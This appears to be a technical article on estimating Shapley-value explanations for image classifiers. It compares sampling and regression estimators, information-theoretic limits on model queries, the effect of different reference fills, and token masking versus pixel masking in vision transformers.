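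### Why the two games do not compare the two networks

Comparing the ResNet-18 and transformer maps can't establish that the two networks use different evidence, because the components and the removal method differ as well as the model. A grey superpixel remains in the image as a grey shape with an irregular outline, while an empty token contains no picture content. The Shapley values also sum to different totals, because the fully hidden image is plain grey for ResNet-18 and a set of empty tokens for the transformer.

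A comparison would have to change one thing at a time.

| Question | Keep the same | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Does the shape of the components matter? | ResNet-18, grey fill | Superpixels or square blocks |
| Does the removal method matter? | ViT-32-384, 16 blocks | Empty tokens or grey pixels |
| Do the networks differ? | 16 square blocks, grey fill | ResNet-18 or ViT-32-384 |

The last comparison would still combine the effects of architecture and training, and grey squares may disrupt one network more than the other.

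### Sampling random orders

Each added component doubles the number of coalitions, so larger games require sampling. The simplest method, permutation sampling, restores the components in a random sample of the possible orders and averages each component's changes in score. Every order starts with the empty image and ends with the full one, so the classifier scores those two images once and then needs n − 1 more runs for each order.

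The standard error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. The number of runs needed can grow quickly with n. For example, suppose the score is 0 when fewer than half of the components are visible and 1 otherwise. Every Shapley value is 1/n, but in each order a single component changes the score from 0 to 1. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the Shapley value then takes 100(n − 1) orders, or 100(n − 1)² runs.

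| Components | Runs for a 10% standard error | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16,900 | 16,384 |
| 60 | 348,100 | about 10¹⁸ |
| 247 | about 6 million | about 2 × 10⁷⁴ |

With 14 components, sampling takes more classifier runs than the exact calculation. With 60, it takes far fewer, but 348,100 runs is still a lot for one photograph. The number of runs needed for a real classifier depends on how much each component's contribution varies between orders.

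### KernelSHAP's weighted regression

KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version of LIME's regression, predicts the worth of each coalition as a base value plus one coefficient for each visible component. To return the Shapley values, it gives a coalition with t of the n components the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, t) · t · (n − t)],

where C(n, t) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit has to match those two scores exactly. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, write the weight as 1/C(n − 2, t − 1). This is n times as large for every coalition, so the fitted coefficients are the same.

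With 14 components, a coalition of one or 13 components has 924 times the weight of a coalition of seven. There are 3,432 coalitions of seven and only 14 of one, but the coalitions of one still have nearly four times as much weight in total.

In the dog example, the six coalitions between empty and full all have the same weight. The fit must match the scores of the empty coalition, 0.10, and the full coalition, 0.90. Under that constraint, the Shapley values of 0.50 for the head, 0.25 for the body and 0.05 for the background give the smallest squared error. The fitted scores for the six intermediate coalitions are each off by 0.05 or 0.10, because a sum of separate effects can't reproduce the two interactions.

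In a larger game, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions. Each sampled coalition helps estimate all the coefficients. The fit forces the coefficients to add up to the total however few coalitions it uses, so a correct sum does not show that the individual values are accurate.

### Stratified sampling

SVARM and its extension SVARM-IQ rearrange the Shapley formula. They average the worths of coalitions that contain a component and subtract the average worth of those that don't, instead of measuring changes in score. Both averages give each coalition size the same weight. Coalitions that contain the dog's head have mean worths of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 for sizes one, two and three, which average 0.70. Coalitions without it have mean worths of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 for sizes zero, one and two, which average 0.20. The difference, 0.50, is the head's Shapley value.

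Stratified SVARM estimates each of these means separately. Running the classifier once with only the head and background visible updates one mean for each of the three components. For the head and the background, this is the mean score when that component is present and two components are visible in total. For the body, it is the mean score when the body is absent and the two others are visible. Permutation sampling needs the scores of two coalitions that differ only in one component to update that component. Stratified SVARM also runs all the very small and very large coalitions, since there are few of them, and samples from the sizes in between.

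The method works best when coalitions of the same size have similar worths. In the invented game above, where only the number of visible components matters, a single sample for each mean gives the exact Shapley values. For a given number of runs, the variance bound proved by Kolpaczki and colleagues grows with the logarithm of n, while the usual bound for permutation sampling grows in proportion to n.

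SVARM-IQ applies the same idea to pairs by grouping coalitions according to whether they contain both members of a pair, only one or neither. Kolpaczki and colleagues tested it on a photograph divided into 16 blocks, allowing 5,000 model runs, or 7.6% of the 65,536 needed for the exact calculation. The resulting map of values and interactions looked almost identical to the exact one. With the same number of model runs, permutation sampling got the size and even the sign of some interactions wrong. It was at a particular disadvantage because each order provides information only about the 15 of 120 pairs that are adjacent in it. SVARM-IQ also had the lower average error over 30 repetitions.

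The advantage over KernelSHAP is much less clear. In the game with 14 grey superpixels, a version of Stratified SVARM that never draws the same coalition twice had about the same error as KernelSHAP. For another interaction index on ResNet-18, regression was more accurate than SVARM-IQ. Muschalik and colleagues compared the methods on 100 games from different areas of machine learning. Regression methods did best at explaining single predictions, while the stratified methods did best at tasks such as valuing training data, where the size of a coalition strongly affects its worth. Regression became less accurate when interactions among many players dominated. KernelSHAP is a reasonable default for an image classifier, but another method could be more accurate for an image that the network recognises only when many parts are visible together.

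### Current practice with shapiq

Muschalik and colleagues built the comparison into shapiq, an open-source Python package. It provides exact calculation, seven estimators for Shapley values alone and seven for interactions. It also includes stored games with up to 16 players, in which the worth of every coalition is already known, so developers can test a new estimator without rerunning the underlying models.

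*Explaining a Vision Transformer*, a worked example in the shapiq documentation, divides an image into nine blocks, hides the absent ones inside the transformer and estimates the Shapley values using KernelSHAP with a budget of 50 runs. It then estimates the interactions between pairs of blocks using a related regression method, also with 50 runs. The image is random noise, so the values illustrate only the procedure. The Shapley values add up to 0.037, the total to be divided among the blocks, as KernelSHAP requires.

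A budget of 50 runs is adequate for a demonstration but a poor choice for real work. There are 45 unknowns (nine single values and 36 pair interactions), so the budget leaves hardly any room to average out errors. Running all 512 coalitions would remove the sampling error, and most computers could still do it quickly.

Adding the pairs is often worthwhile. In tests by Muschalik and colleagues, single values and pair interactions together reproduced the worths of coalitions much better than Shapley values alone. For the dog, the two pair interactions account for all of the remaining error. But pairs give users more to read, with 120 pairs for 16 blocks, and the researchers warn that too many interactions can overload users and lead them to misread the explanation.

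Some analysts use far more components. Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, divided a photograph of a brown bear into 247 superpixels for the convolutional network EfficientNet-B0. They replaced absent superpixels with the average of 50 random images and sampled 50,000 orders. The calculation took about an hour per 1,000 samples on a supercomputer with A100 graphics processors, or around 50 hours in total. Much of the computing time went into estimating the joint effect of each pair of superpixels, which requires extra runs for about half of the pairs in each order.

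Seven of the ten superpixels with the highest Shapley values lay on the bear's shoulders, so a list of the highest values can show one part of the animal repeatedly. To get a more varied selection, Czarnecki and colleagues reduced the values of superpixels that interacted strongly with those already chosen. The new selection had 27% less total Shapley value but 67% less joint effect between its members. The game is too large to check the estimates against exact values, but running the sampling twice with different random orders would show how stable the top ten are.

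A standard vision transformer divides an image into 196 patches, so treating each patch as a component gives a number in the same range. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) instead trains a model to estimate the values.

### How many components a limited number of runs can support

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, a paper from April 2026, ask how many runs any method would need, however clever. They assume that only k of the d components matter and that the analyst wants to know which ones. If every choice of k components is equally likely, identifying the right one takes

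H = log₂ C(d, k) bits.

There are about 5.5 million ways to choose 5 of 60 components, so identifying one choice takes about 22 bits. Identifying a choice of 5 from 10,000 takes about 60 bits. If each run gave only a yes or a no, T runs could distinguish at most 2ᵀ possibilities, so the analyst would need at least 23 runs for 60 components and at least 60 runs for 10,000.

A numerical score can carry more than one bit of information, or much less if it is noisy. Karakaya and Ercetin's main model adds up the effects of the visible components and then adds random noise, so one run supplies ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits. If the two variances are equal, each run supplies half a bit, so getting 22 bits takes at least 45 runs and getting 60 bits takes about 120.

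Let C be the most information that one run can supply on average. The central theorem states that if H/T stays above C as the number of runs T grows, the probability of choosing the wrong set approaches 1, whichever coalitions are chosen and however the results are analyzed. If H/T is below C, searching every possible set finds the right one with probability approaching 1, at least in the linear model with noise.

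Practical methods need more runs than this limit. In a simulation with 12 components, two of which mattered, the full search became reliable at about the number of runs the theory predicts. Lasso, a regression that favours few nonzero coefficients and resembles LIME, needed more. Ordinary regression, which resembles KernelSHAP, needed the most.

Karakaya and Ercetin then used a photograph of an astronaut. In place of a trained classifier, they used a formula that added up the brightness inside a rectangle around the face and added noise. With 800 runs, the estimated map showed the face when the components were about 60 superpixels, but not when they were about 10,000 single pixels. In another test, they used 300 runs and increased the number of superpixels. The correlation between the estimated and true maps was high with well under 150 superpixels, fell quickly between 150 and 300, and approached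 zero beyond that.

### What the limit assumes

A simpler explanation for that fall is that the regression has to estimate one coefficient for each superpixel, and 300 runs give it only 300 equations. The entropy H of choosing a few components does not explain the fall well, because if k is 5, going from 150 to 300 superpixels raises H only from 29 to 34 bits.

Karakaya and Ercetin's separate result covers explanations in which every component has a value, which is closer to what a Shapley explanation provides. Placing each of d values at one of 16 levels takes 4d bits, or 240 bits for 60 components and 40,000 bits for 10,000. At half a bit per run, this requires at least 480 and 80,000 runs, respectively. The minimum number of runs therefore grows in proportion to the number of components rather than with its logarithm.

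The number of important components also usually increases when the division becomes finer. A face that covers 6 of 60 superpixels covers about 1,000 of 10,000 equal cells, which raises H from 26 bits to about 4,700. This higher figure assumes that 1,000 scattered cells are as likely as 1,000 cells in the shape of a face. If the analyst knows that the region is a rectangle on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, only about 25 million possibilities remain, and 25 bits are enough. The limit is strict for a given set of possibilities, but prior knowledge about images can make that set much smaller.

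Real explanations may not be sparse either. In the Labrador photograph, all 16 blocks had positive values, so a search for the few important blocks would have had no clear stopping point.

Under the theorem, an answer is also wrong if any single component is wrong. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier used the face would accept a map that includes one superpixel of collar. The astronaut tests measured correlation, which can be high despite such small errors, so they do not test the theorem under its own definition of a wrong answer.

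The treatment of interactions is a more serious problem for Shapley explanations. Karakaya and Ercetin fit a sum of separate effects and count whatever it misses, which they call curvature, as noise. In a simulation with interactions but no random noise, regression kept choosing wrong components even when the separate effects were fairly strong. This is a useful warning about small samples, but interactions are part of the score that the Shapley value divides, and a classifier normally gives the same score each time it receives the same image. With 14 superpixels, KernelSHAP has no error once it has used all 16,384 coalitions, however strong the interactions are.

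Karakaya and Ercetin model the curvature as Gaussian noise because this gives a lower bound on the information in each run. The true amount may be higher, so the bound can show that an explanation is possible but not that one is impossible. For a real classifier, the calculated limit is therefore a guide to when sampling becomes risky.

An analyst with 300 model runs should avoid an ordinary regression on 300 superpixels. Merging them into 60 regions leaves five runs per coefficient, but it also changes the game, so a merged region's Shapley value need not equal the sum of its superpixels' values. Repeating the estimate with new random coalitions measures the remaining sampling error but not the effect of merging on the explanation, because every repetition uses the same 60 regions.

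## Experiments that change the reference value

An experiment on the reference value changes only what fills the hidden regions and keeps the image, components, classifier and score the same. Any difference between the maps beyond sampling error then comes from the fill. Few published experiments do exactly this with Shapley values. More often, researchers measure how well different fills hide an object, or change the fill in a related method such as LIME.

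### What each fill leaves visible

A "grey" reference value can mean one of three colours. Mid-grey is halfway between black and white, about (128, 128, 128) on the usual scale from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. The dataset mean is the average colour of the training images, which for ImageNet is (124, 116, 104), a slightly brown grey. The image mean is the average colour of the photograph being explained, so it is greenish for a dog on a lawn. A "zero" reference can be black or the dataset mean, depending on whether the analyst sets it before or after preprocessing.

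Filling a region with a flat colour removes its texture but leaves its outline. This matters most with superpixels, because their edges often follow the edges of objects, and a grey bird-shaped patch still looks like a bird. The patch also creates new edges where it meets the visible pixels. Ren and colleagues give the example of several blacked-out regions that form a black line, which a network could treat as a new feature. Black barely changes a region that is already dark, so *Hide and Seek* (2026) also includes a white fill.

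Noise replaces each pixel with a random value. It removes colour and texture but adds a fine grain that few photographs contain. One of the eleven simple fills in *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shuffles a region's own pixels, which keeps their exact colours but not their arrangement.

*Hide and Seek* makes a blurred fill by blurring the whole image with a Gaussian filter 20 pixels wide and copying the result into the hidden region. The blur removes fine detail but largely preserves the region's average colour. Pixels near the boundary pick up some colour from outside the region.

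Inpainting uses a generative model to fill in the hidden region from its surroundings. It usually leaves no visible patch, but it can add a plausible object that was not in the original image.

| Fill | What can remain of the hidden region | What the fill can add |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, black or white | Outline | A flat shape with sharp edges |
| Noise | Outline | Fine grain |
| Blur | Average colour and coarse shape | A patch that looks out of focus |
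| Shuffled pixels | Exact colours | Random texture |
| Inpainting | Whatever the surroundings reveal | New objects or background |

### How well the fills hide an object

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen tested four fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They used a segmentation network to find the bird in each, filled exactly that region, and ran the convolutional network Inception-v3 on the result.

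| Bird region | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the background, since a lake makes some species more likely than others. But the visible background was the same in all four cases, so the differences in accuracy come from the fills. Noise hid the birds best, even though the inpainted photographs looked far more realistic, so a natural-looking fill does not always remove the most information.

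Agarwal and Nguyen entirely blurred 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a radius of 10 pixels, and the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. With this blur as the reference, the components' Shapley values therefore sum to 0.32 less on average than with a reference for which that probability is zero.

Grey also biases the classifier towards a few classes when it covers many superpixels at once. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs, with 500 altered images for each. For about 20.5% of these 100,000 images, the classifier's top answer was one of three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). With inpainting instead of grey, the top answers were spread almost evenly over the classes.

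In one experiment, a classifier assigned a photograph of a freight car a class probability of 0.832. Greying out superpixels in the background while leaving the car visible reduced the probability to 0.003. Suppose an analyst treats the car and the background as two components, and both the empty image and the background alone score close to zero. The car's Shapley value is then about 0.42 and the background's about 0.41. These values could mean that the classifier relies on the background about as much as on the car, or that it doesn't recognise a freight car surrounded by grey shapes. Inpainting the same background reduced the probability less, which supports the second explanation.

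### Inpainting as part of an explanation

Agarwal and Nguyen then replaced grey with inpainting in LIME and in a method that slides a single patch across the image. Their inpainter was DeepFill-v1, and the classifier was ResNet-50. In one test, they drew a box around the highlighted area and counted an error if this box did not overlap enough with the labelled box around the object. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, inpainting reduced LIME's error rate from 28.05% to 26.55% and the sliding patch's from 41.9% to 38.95%. Drawing a box around the entire photograph gave an error rate of about 39%, so the sliding patch did no better than this even with inpainting.

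LIME's deletion score also improved, from 0.136 to 0.117 on ImageNet and from 0.192 to 0.158 on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. The test replaced deleted pixels with zeros for both versions, so the inpainting version did not benefit from being tested with its own fill. The deletion score is better evidence than the overlap with objects, because it depends on the classifier's response.

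The study dates from 2019, and researchers have since used inpainting more widely. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes medical studies that replaced lesions with healthy tissue or removed tumours from scans, as well as newer methods that edit images with diffusion models. Better inpainters still depend on what remains visible. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), the inpainter LaMa filled superpixels that had contained three rose hips. Traces of the fruit remained along the superpixels' borders, and LaMa used them to redraw the rose hips.

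To solve this problem, *Inpainting Insights* expands the hidden region by a few pixels. In a Shapley calculation, hiding one superpixel then also hides a strip of its neighbours, even those the coalition is supposed to keep. The Shapley values still add up correctly, but they no longer correspond exactly to the original superpixels.

Inpainting is also harder in a Shapley calculation than in the tests by Agarwal and Nguyen. They found that DeepFill-v1 could replace a bird with background, but when only the bird was visible, it failed to fill in the background and pasted feathers and beaks around the bird instead. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so images with one visible component out of 14 together count as much as images with 13. When nothing is visible, the inpainter has no surroundings to use, and the classifier's score for whatever it generates determines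 the total that the components share.

Computing time is another limit. A grey fill takes almost no time, but Agarwal and Nguyen report 0.2 seconds per image for DeepFill-v1 on a graphics processor. At that speed, filling all 16,384 coalitions of 14 superpixels takes about 55 minutes for one photograph, not counting the time to run the classifier.

### Learning the reference value

Ren and colleagues judge a reference value by whether it removes interactions without creating new ones, not by how natural it looks. Suppose a network recognises a bird's head only when it can see the forehead, eyes and beak together. If blurring is meant to remove the forehead but leaves it partly visible, some of this joint effect remains, and the calculation attributes it to the eyes and beak.

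They turned this criterion into a ratio, R, and tested it on 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10.

1. Divide each image into an 8 by 8 grid and hide a random set of cells.
2. Add up the absolute sizes of all interactions in the altered image.
3. Subtract the same total for an image of white noise, because even noise produces some weak interactions.
4. Divide by the total for the original image.

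A low R means the fill removed most of the interactions and added few. A value above 1 means the altered image had more interaction than the original, even after the correction for noise.

| Fill | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Of the three simple fills, the mean was best on MNIST and worst on CIFAR-10, while zero was the reverse. A fill that works well for one dataset may therefore be a poor default for another.

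Finding the best reference directly would require checking an exponential number of interactions. Ren and colleagues use a shortcut based on their proof that wrong reference values break large interactions into smaller ones. They measure how much a component changes the score when no more than a fifth of the components are visible, then adjust the reference by gradient descent to reduce these changes. For ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, this took 3 hours and 44 minutes on one graphics card. The method also requires full access to the model, because the gradients pass through the network.

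The learned reference had the lowest R on both datasets, partly because its training reduces the quantity that R measures. The training can also suppress a real effect. If a classifier recognises a dog from its nose alone, the nose should change the score a lot when little else is visible, but the training penalises this kind of change.

The criterion also has a useless solution, in which the reference for a photograph is the photograph itself. Hiding a component then changes nothing, so every interaction and every Shapley value is zero. Using one reference for many different photographs prevents this, but the learned colour can still be close to the original where most of the photographs look alike.

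Ren and colleagues also tested their method on 100 artificial functions. It recovered about 98% of the correct reference values, whether it started from 0, 0.5 or 1. This shows that the training works, but "correct" here means the values that make the function's interactions simplest. These values are not always unique. In one example, an input has two equally good reference values, 0.5 and −0.5, because it appears in two products.

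A test with known Shapley values is less conclusive. The researchers built a decision tree for digits, worked out the correct value for every pixel and counted how many values were correct with each reference. In the main results, the learned reference scored 96.84% and the others about 93%. In an appendix, all the references scored between 90.82% and 90.87% on a tree in which a pixel counts only if it is bright in both the image and the average digit. Most pixels in these images are blank and should have a value of zero, so even a poor reference can score a high percentage.

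### Maps that highlight the object

For CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues learned a separate flat colour as the reference for each cell of the 8 by 8 grid. They compared the resulting Shapley values with those from a zero reference on the same grid. Most of the credit went to the background with the zero reference and to the object with the learned colours. They showed this in example images but did not report how often it happened.

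The learned maps look more sensible, but this does not show that they are more faithful to the classifier. A network trained on photographs of boats may use the water to recognize them. If it does, a map that highlights only the boat leaves out something the network relies on, even if the map matches what a person would point to.

The learned colours could also move credit to the object without showing what the classifier uses. A plain patch of sky is easier to match with one flat colour than a dog's face is. If the learned colour is close to the sky, hiding that cell barely changes the image, so its Shapley value must be close to zero. The zero reference may have had the opposite problem, crediting the background because it created strong edges there. The example images aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

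A stronger test would use a classifier whose evidence the researchers control. For example, Nagarajan and colleagues put a red marker on training images of dogs. If an experiment confirmed that the trained classifier used the marker, researchers could explain the same images with several fills and check which fills produced maps that highlight the marker. They could also put the marker in the background, where a map that tends to highlight objects would miss it.

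### Six fills in one comparison

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison. It uses nested shapes as components instead of superpixels. The experiment changes the fill but keeps the rules for finding the shapes the same, using 100 photographs from ImageNet and 100 satellite images from EuroSAT. The table gives the average scores for ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The last column is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

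| Fill | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image mean | 0.882 | 0.252 | 0.630 |
| Mid-grey | 0.875 | 0.244 | 0.631 |
| Uniform noise | 0.852 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| White | 0.839 | 0.186 | 0.653 |
| Blur | 0.822 | 0.192 | 0.630 |
| Black | 0.786 | 0.337 | 0.449 |

The image mean has the best insertion score but the second-worst deletion score, ahead of only black. White has the best deletion score but ranks fourth on insertion. Apart from black, the fills that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other.

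This pattern can appear even if the attributions don't change at all, because the tests put the explanation's own fill into the hidden regions. Suppose an image has two components of equal size, A and B, and two fills give these invented scores:

| Components kept | none | A | B | A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fill | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Second fill | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With either fill, the Shapley values are 0.55 for A and 0.25 for B. But switching to the second fill lowers the insertion score from 0.55 to 0.45 and the deletion score from 0.40 to 0.30. The only difference is that the classifier gives partly hidden images a lower score with the second fill. The same effect could explain much of the difference between grey and white in the table.

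It can't explain the result for black, which has a lower insertion score and a higher deletion score. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unnatural images that black produces on EuroSAT. Another possibility is that forests and water are already dark in many satellite images, so painting them black removes little. Separate scores for the two datasets would show whether the problem is specific to EuroSAT, and comparing bright and dark shapes could then test the second explanation.

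The researchers call their method highly robust to the choice of fill. The similar differences for five of the fills partly support this, but small gaps between the fills should be interpreted cautiously. In the main results, which use larger sets of images, the mid-grey deletion scores are 0.126 on ImageNet and 0.116 on EuroSAT, about half the 0.244 in this comparison. That gap is larger than the range of deletion scores among the five fills other than black. The choice of fill for the test can also matter more than it does here. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), replacing blur with the average colour changed the ranking of the explanation methods.

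### Measuring how far the attributions move

Insertion and deletion scores don't measure how much the Shapley values themselves changed. For a given fill, the scores depend only on the order of the components, so values of 0.55 and 0.25 get the same score as 0.79 and 0.01. Prabhakaran and colleagues do not report how closely the attributions agreed across the six fills. Agarwal and Nguyen measured similarity only between maps that used the same fill with different random samples or settings.

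Researchers can directly measure how the fill changes the Shapley values when an image has few components. With 14 superpixels, evaluating all coalitions under six fills takes 98,304 classifier runs per photograph. For each pair of fills, researchers could report the rank correlation of the Shapley values, the average change as a share of the total and the number of components whose values changed sign. Repeating this for many photographs would show which kinds of images are most sensitive to the choice of fill.

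Each fill sets up a different comparison, so low agreement would not mean that one of the maps contains a mistake, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also points out.

Averaging over several fills makes an explanation depend less on any one of them. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) does this for a method that learns which pixels to keep, because part of an image may have the same colour as one of the fills and a network may treat even a uniform patch as informative. An analyst can average Shapley values over a few chosen fills, just as marginal removal averages them over random reference images.

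Averaging over fills can also hide disagreement between them. A component with a value of +0.3 under a grey fill and −0.3 under a black fill averages to zero, the same as a component that never affects the score. An analyst who reports averages should therefore show each component's range of values next to its average.

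## Full model access compared with an inference API

The fills in the previous experiments all replace pixels in the image. Someone with full access to a vision transformer can remove tokens instead, because the network can run with some of them missing. Someone using the same network through an inference API can only upload an altered image and read the returned labels or scores. Full access and API access may therefore lead to different explanations of the same prediction.

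### Hiding patches inside a transformer

To find the worth of a coalition by dropping tokens, the owner takes four steps.

1. Turn all the patches, typically 196, into tokens and add each token's position vector.
2. Drop the tokens of the hidden patches. The others keep their original position vectors, so a patch from the bottom right corner still counts as bottom right.
3. Run the remaining tokens and the class token through the attention layers.
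4. Read the logit or probability of the class being explained.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) used this procedure with superpixels as well as patches. They dropped every token that covered any part of a hidden superpixel. A visible superpixel therefore loses a strip along its border with hidden neighbours, and a thin one may have no tokens left. In a Shapley calculation, restoring such a superpixel on its own would not change the score.

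Dropping tokens produces sequences of different lengths, which are awkward to process in one batch. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* keeps every token and masks attention instead. In an attention layer, softmax turns scores between tokens into weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the result. Attention masking sets the scores of hidden tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are zero. If the owner does this in every layer and the network reads its prediction from the class token, the output is the same as with dropped tokens. Some transformers average the final tokens instead, so the owner also has to exclude the hidden ones from that average.

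The owner can also blank a token by replacing its content with zeros or a fixed vector. The token stays in the sequence, so other tokens can still attend to it. Suppose the class token gives patches A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the owner hides A. The table shows the resulting weights, leaving out the class token's weight on itself.

| Method | A (hidden) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
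| Dropping, or masking before the softmax | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Masking after the softmax | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Blank token with a score of 0 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Masking after the softmax leaves weights that add up to only a third, so the layer passes on a weaker signal than normal. The blank token still takes a fifth of the weight.

The layer at which masking starts also affects the explanation. After one attention layer, the tokens of the visible patches contain information from the hidden patch, so masking that starts later can't remove all of that information. Sumiyasu and colleagues tested this with MoXI, their method of restoring one patch at a time, on a small transformer and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They varied the layer at which they started masking attention and continued masking through the last layer. Starting earlier identified the important patches better. However, their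 accuracy measurements always removed patches at the input, which favoured explanations that had also removed them early.

### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by how an analyst hides a region. A classifier with this bias responds more to the pattern of hidden regions than to what is still visible.

One study compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. It removed 16-pixel patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first, using the same order for both networks. Removed patches were blacked out for ResNet-50, while the corresponding tokens were dropped for ViT-S.

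When half of each image was hidden at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S's predictions remained spread roughly evenly over the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, and they were largely unrelated to the photograph by the time a quarter of the image was black. ViT-S often kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing, and when its prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one.

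The same pattern appeared with superpixels, other patch sizes and a mean-colour fill. Blur reduced the bias in ResNet-50, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the objects in completely blurred photographs, so part of the improvement may come from information that the blur did not hide.

The researchers then measured how this bias affects LIME. They explained each prediction with eight fill colours, including black and white, and checked whether the same patches ranked highest. For ResNet-50, explanations with different colours agreed little more than random ones. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, they agreed perfectly because no colour enters the calculation, so the agreement doesn't show that the explanations are correct.

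In a more informative test, they removed the top patches according to four explanations: the network's own, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation changed them fastest, and the random one had little effect. This is evidence that the ViT-S explanations identified something specific to that network. The test used LIME, but a Shapley calculation uses the same kind of altered images, including many with very little left visible, so it probably has the same problem.

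When Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, its own explanation also performed better. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to handle black patches, but an owner who retrains the network is then explaining a different network.

### Black pixels and dropped tokens in the same transformer

The comparison of ResNet-50 with ViT-S changes both the network and the removal method. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also blacked out pixels for ViT-S. This produced much less bias than blacking out pixels for ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself. If the service runs a transformer, an API user gets that part without access to tokens.

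*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* compares more removal methods on the same classifiers. The researchers used the transformer ViT-Base on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, X-rays of bones and joints, and photographs of pets. They hid random patches and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from those for the complete image. Without changing the network's weights, they tried five methods:

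- masking attention before the softmax
- masking attention after the softmax
- setting the pixels to zero
- setting the tokens to zero
- pasting in patches from other images

They also fine-tuned the classifier on partly hidden images, once with attention masking and once with zeroed pixels.

Most methods worked well with less than a quarter of the patches hidden. As more were hidden, the predictions of the networks without fine-tuning shifted more and more. The two versions fine-tuned on partial images did best throughout, and the one with black squares worked about as well as the one with masked attention. In this experiment, being able to fine-tune the network gave its owner a bigger advantage than being able to remove tokens.

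The measure favours fine-tuning because the researchers trained the fine-tuned networks to minimise the same distance. But accuracy on the true labels showed a similar pattern, so this bias can't be the whole explanation.

The result seems to conflict with the finding by Jain and colleagues that transformers don't need retraining. They trained a ViT-S with half of its tokens dropped, and it kept its original answers about as often as the standard version did. The results may disagree partly because Jain and colleagues counted changes in the top answer, while a distance between probabilities also reflects a drop from 0.95 to 0.60. The networks and datasets differed too. The relevant measure for Shapley values is the change in probability. Shapley values give every coalition size the same total weight, and about three quarters of those sizes hide more than a quarter of the image, where the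 lack of fine-tuning made the most difference.

### Fine-tuning changes what "missing" means

The owner fine-tunes a copy of the classifier f, called the surrogate g, to predict f's probabilities for a complete image from a random part of it. Frye and colleagues trained a network for the same purpose. In both cases, the best possible prediction is the conditional average of f's probabilities given the visible part.

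Fine-tuning the network to tolerate missing patches also switches the explanation to conditional removal, which can credit the rails in a photograph of a train even if the original classifier f ignores them. A model owner who wants to know whether f itself uses the rails should start with the original weights and accept less natural inputs.

The owner can check part of this by comparing f and g. If they give different scores for the intact image, the explanation divides the wrong total among the image components. The owner can also run both networks on images that show only the suspected background, to see whether fine-tuning gave that background new influence.

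Training the surrogate g requires only f's predictions for complete images. An API user with enough photographs, and permission to use the service for this, could therefore train their own surrogate without sending any repainted images. Their surrogate would probably have a different architecture from f, which is another reason it might behave differently.

### Training an explainer

The owner can also train a second network, an explainer, to estimate the Shapley values of all 196 patches at once, as ViT Shapley does in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*.

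1. Copy a trained transformer and add output layers that return one number for each patch and class.
2. Give this explainer a complete image, and give the surrogate 32 random coalitions of its patches.
3. For each coalition, add up the explainer's numbers for the visible patches and compare the sum with the surrogate's change in score from the empty image.
4. Adjust the explainer to reduce the squared difference, drawing coalitions with KernelSHAP's weights. Repeat for many images.

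Training the explainer requires no exact Shapley values. The average distance between its list of estimated values and the exact list is provably at most √(2H(L − L*)). Here L is the explainer's training loss, L* is the loss that exact Shapley values would give, and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/195, or about 5.9, for 196 patches. If L exceeds L* by 0.01, the bound is 0.34, which is large for probabilities between 0 and 1. Because L* is unknown, the formula mainly justifies the training method and gives little information about the accuracy of any particular map.

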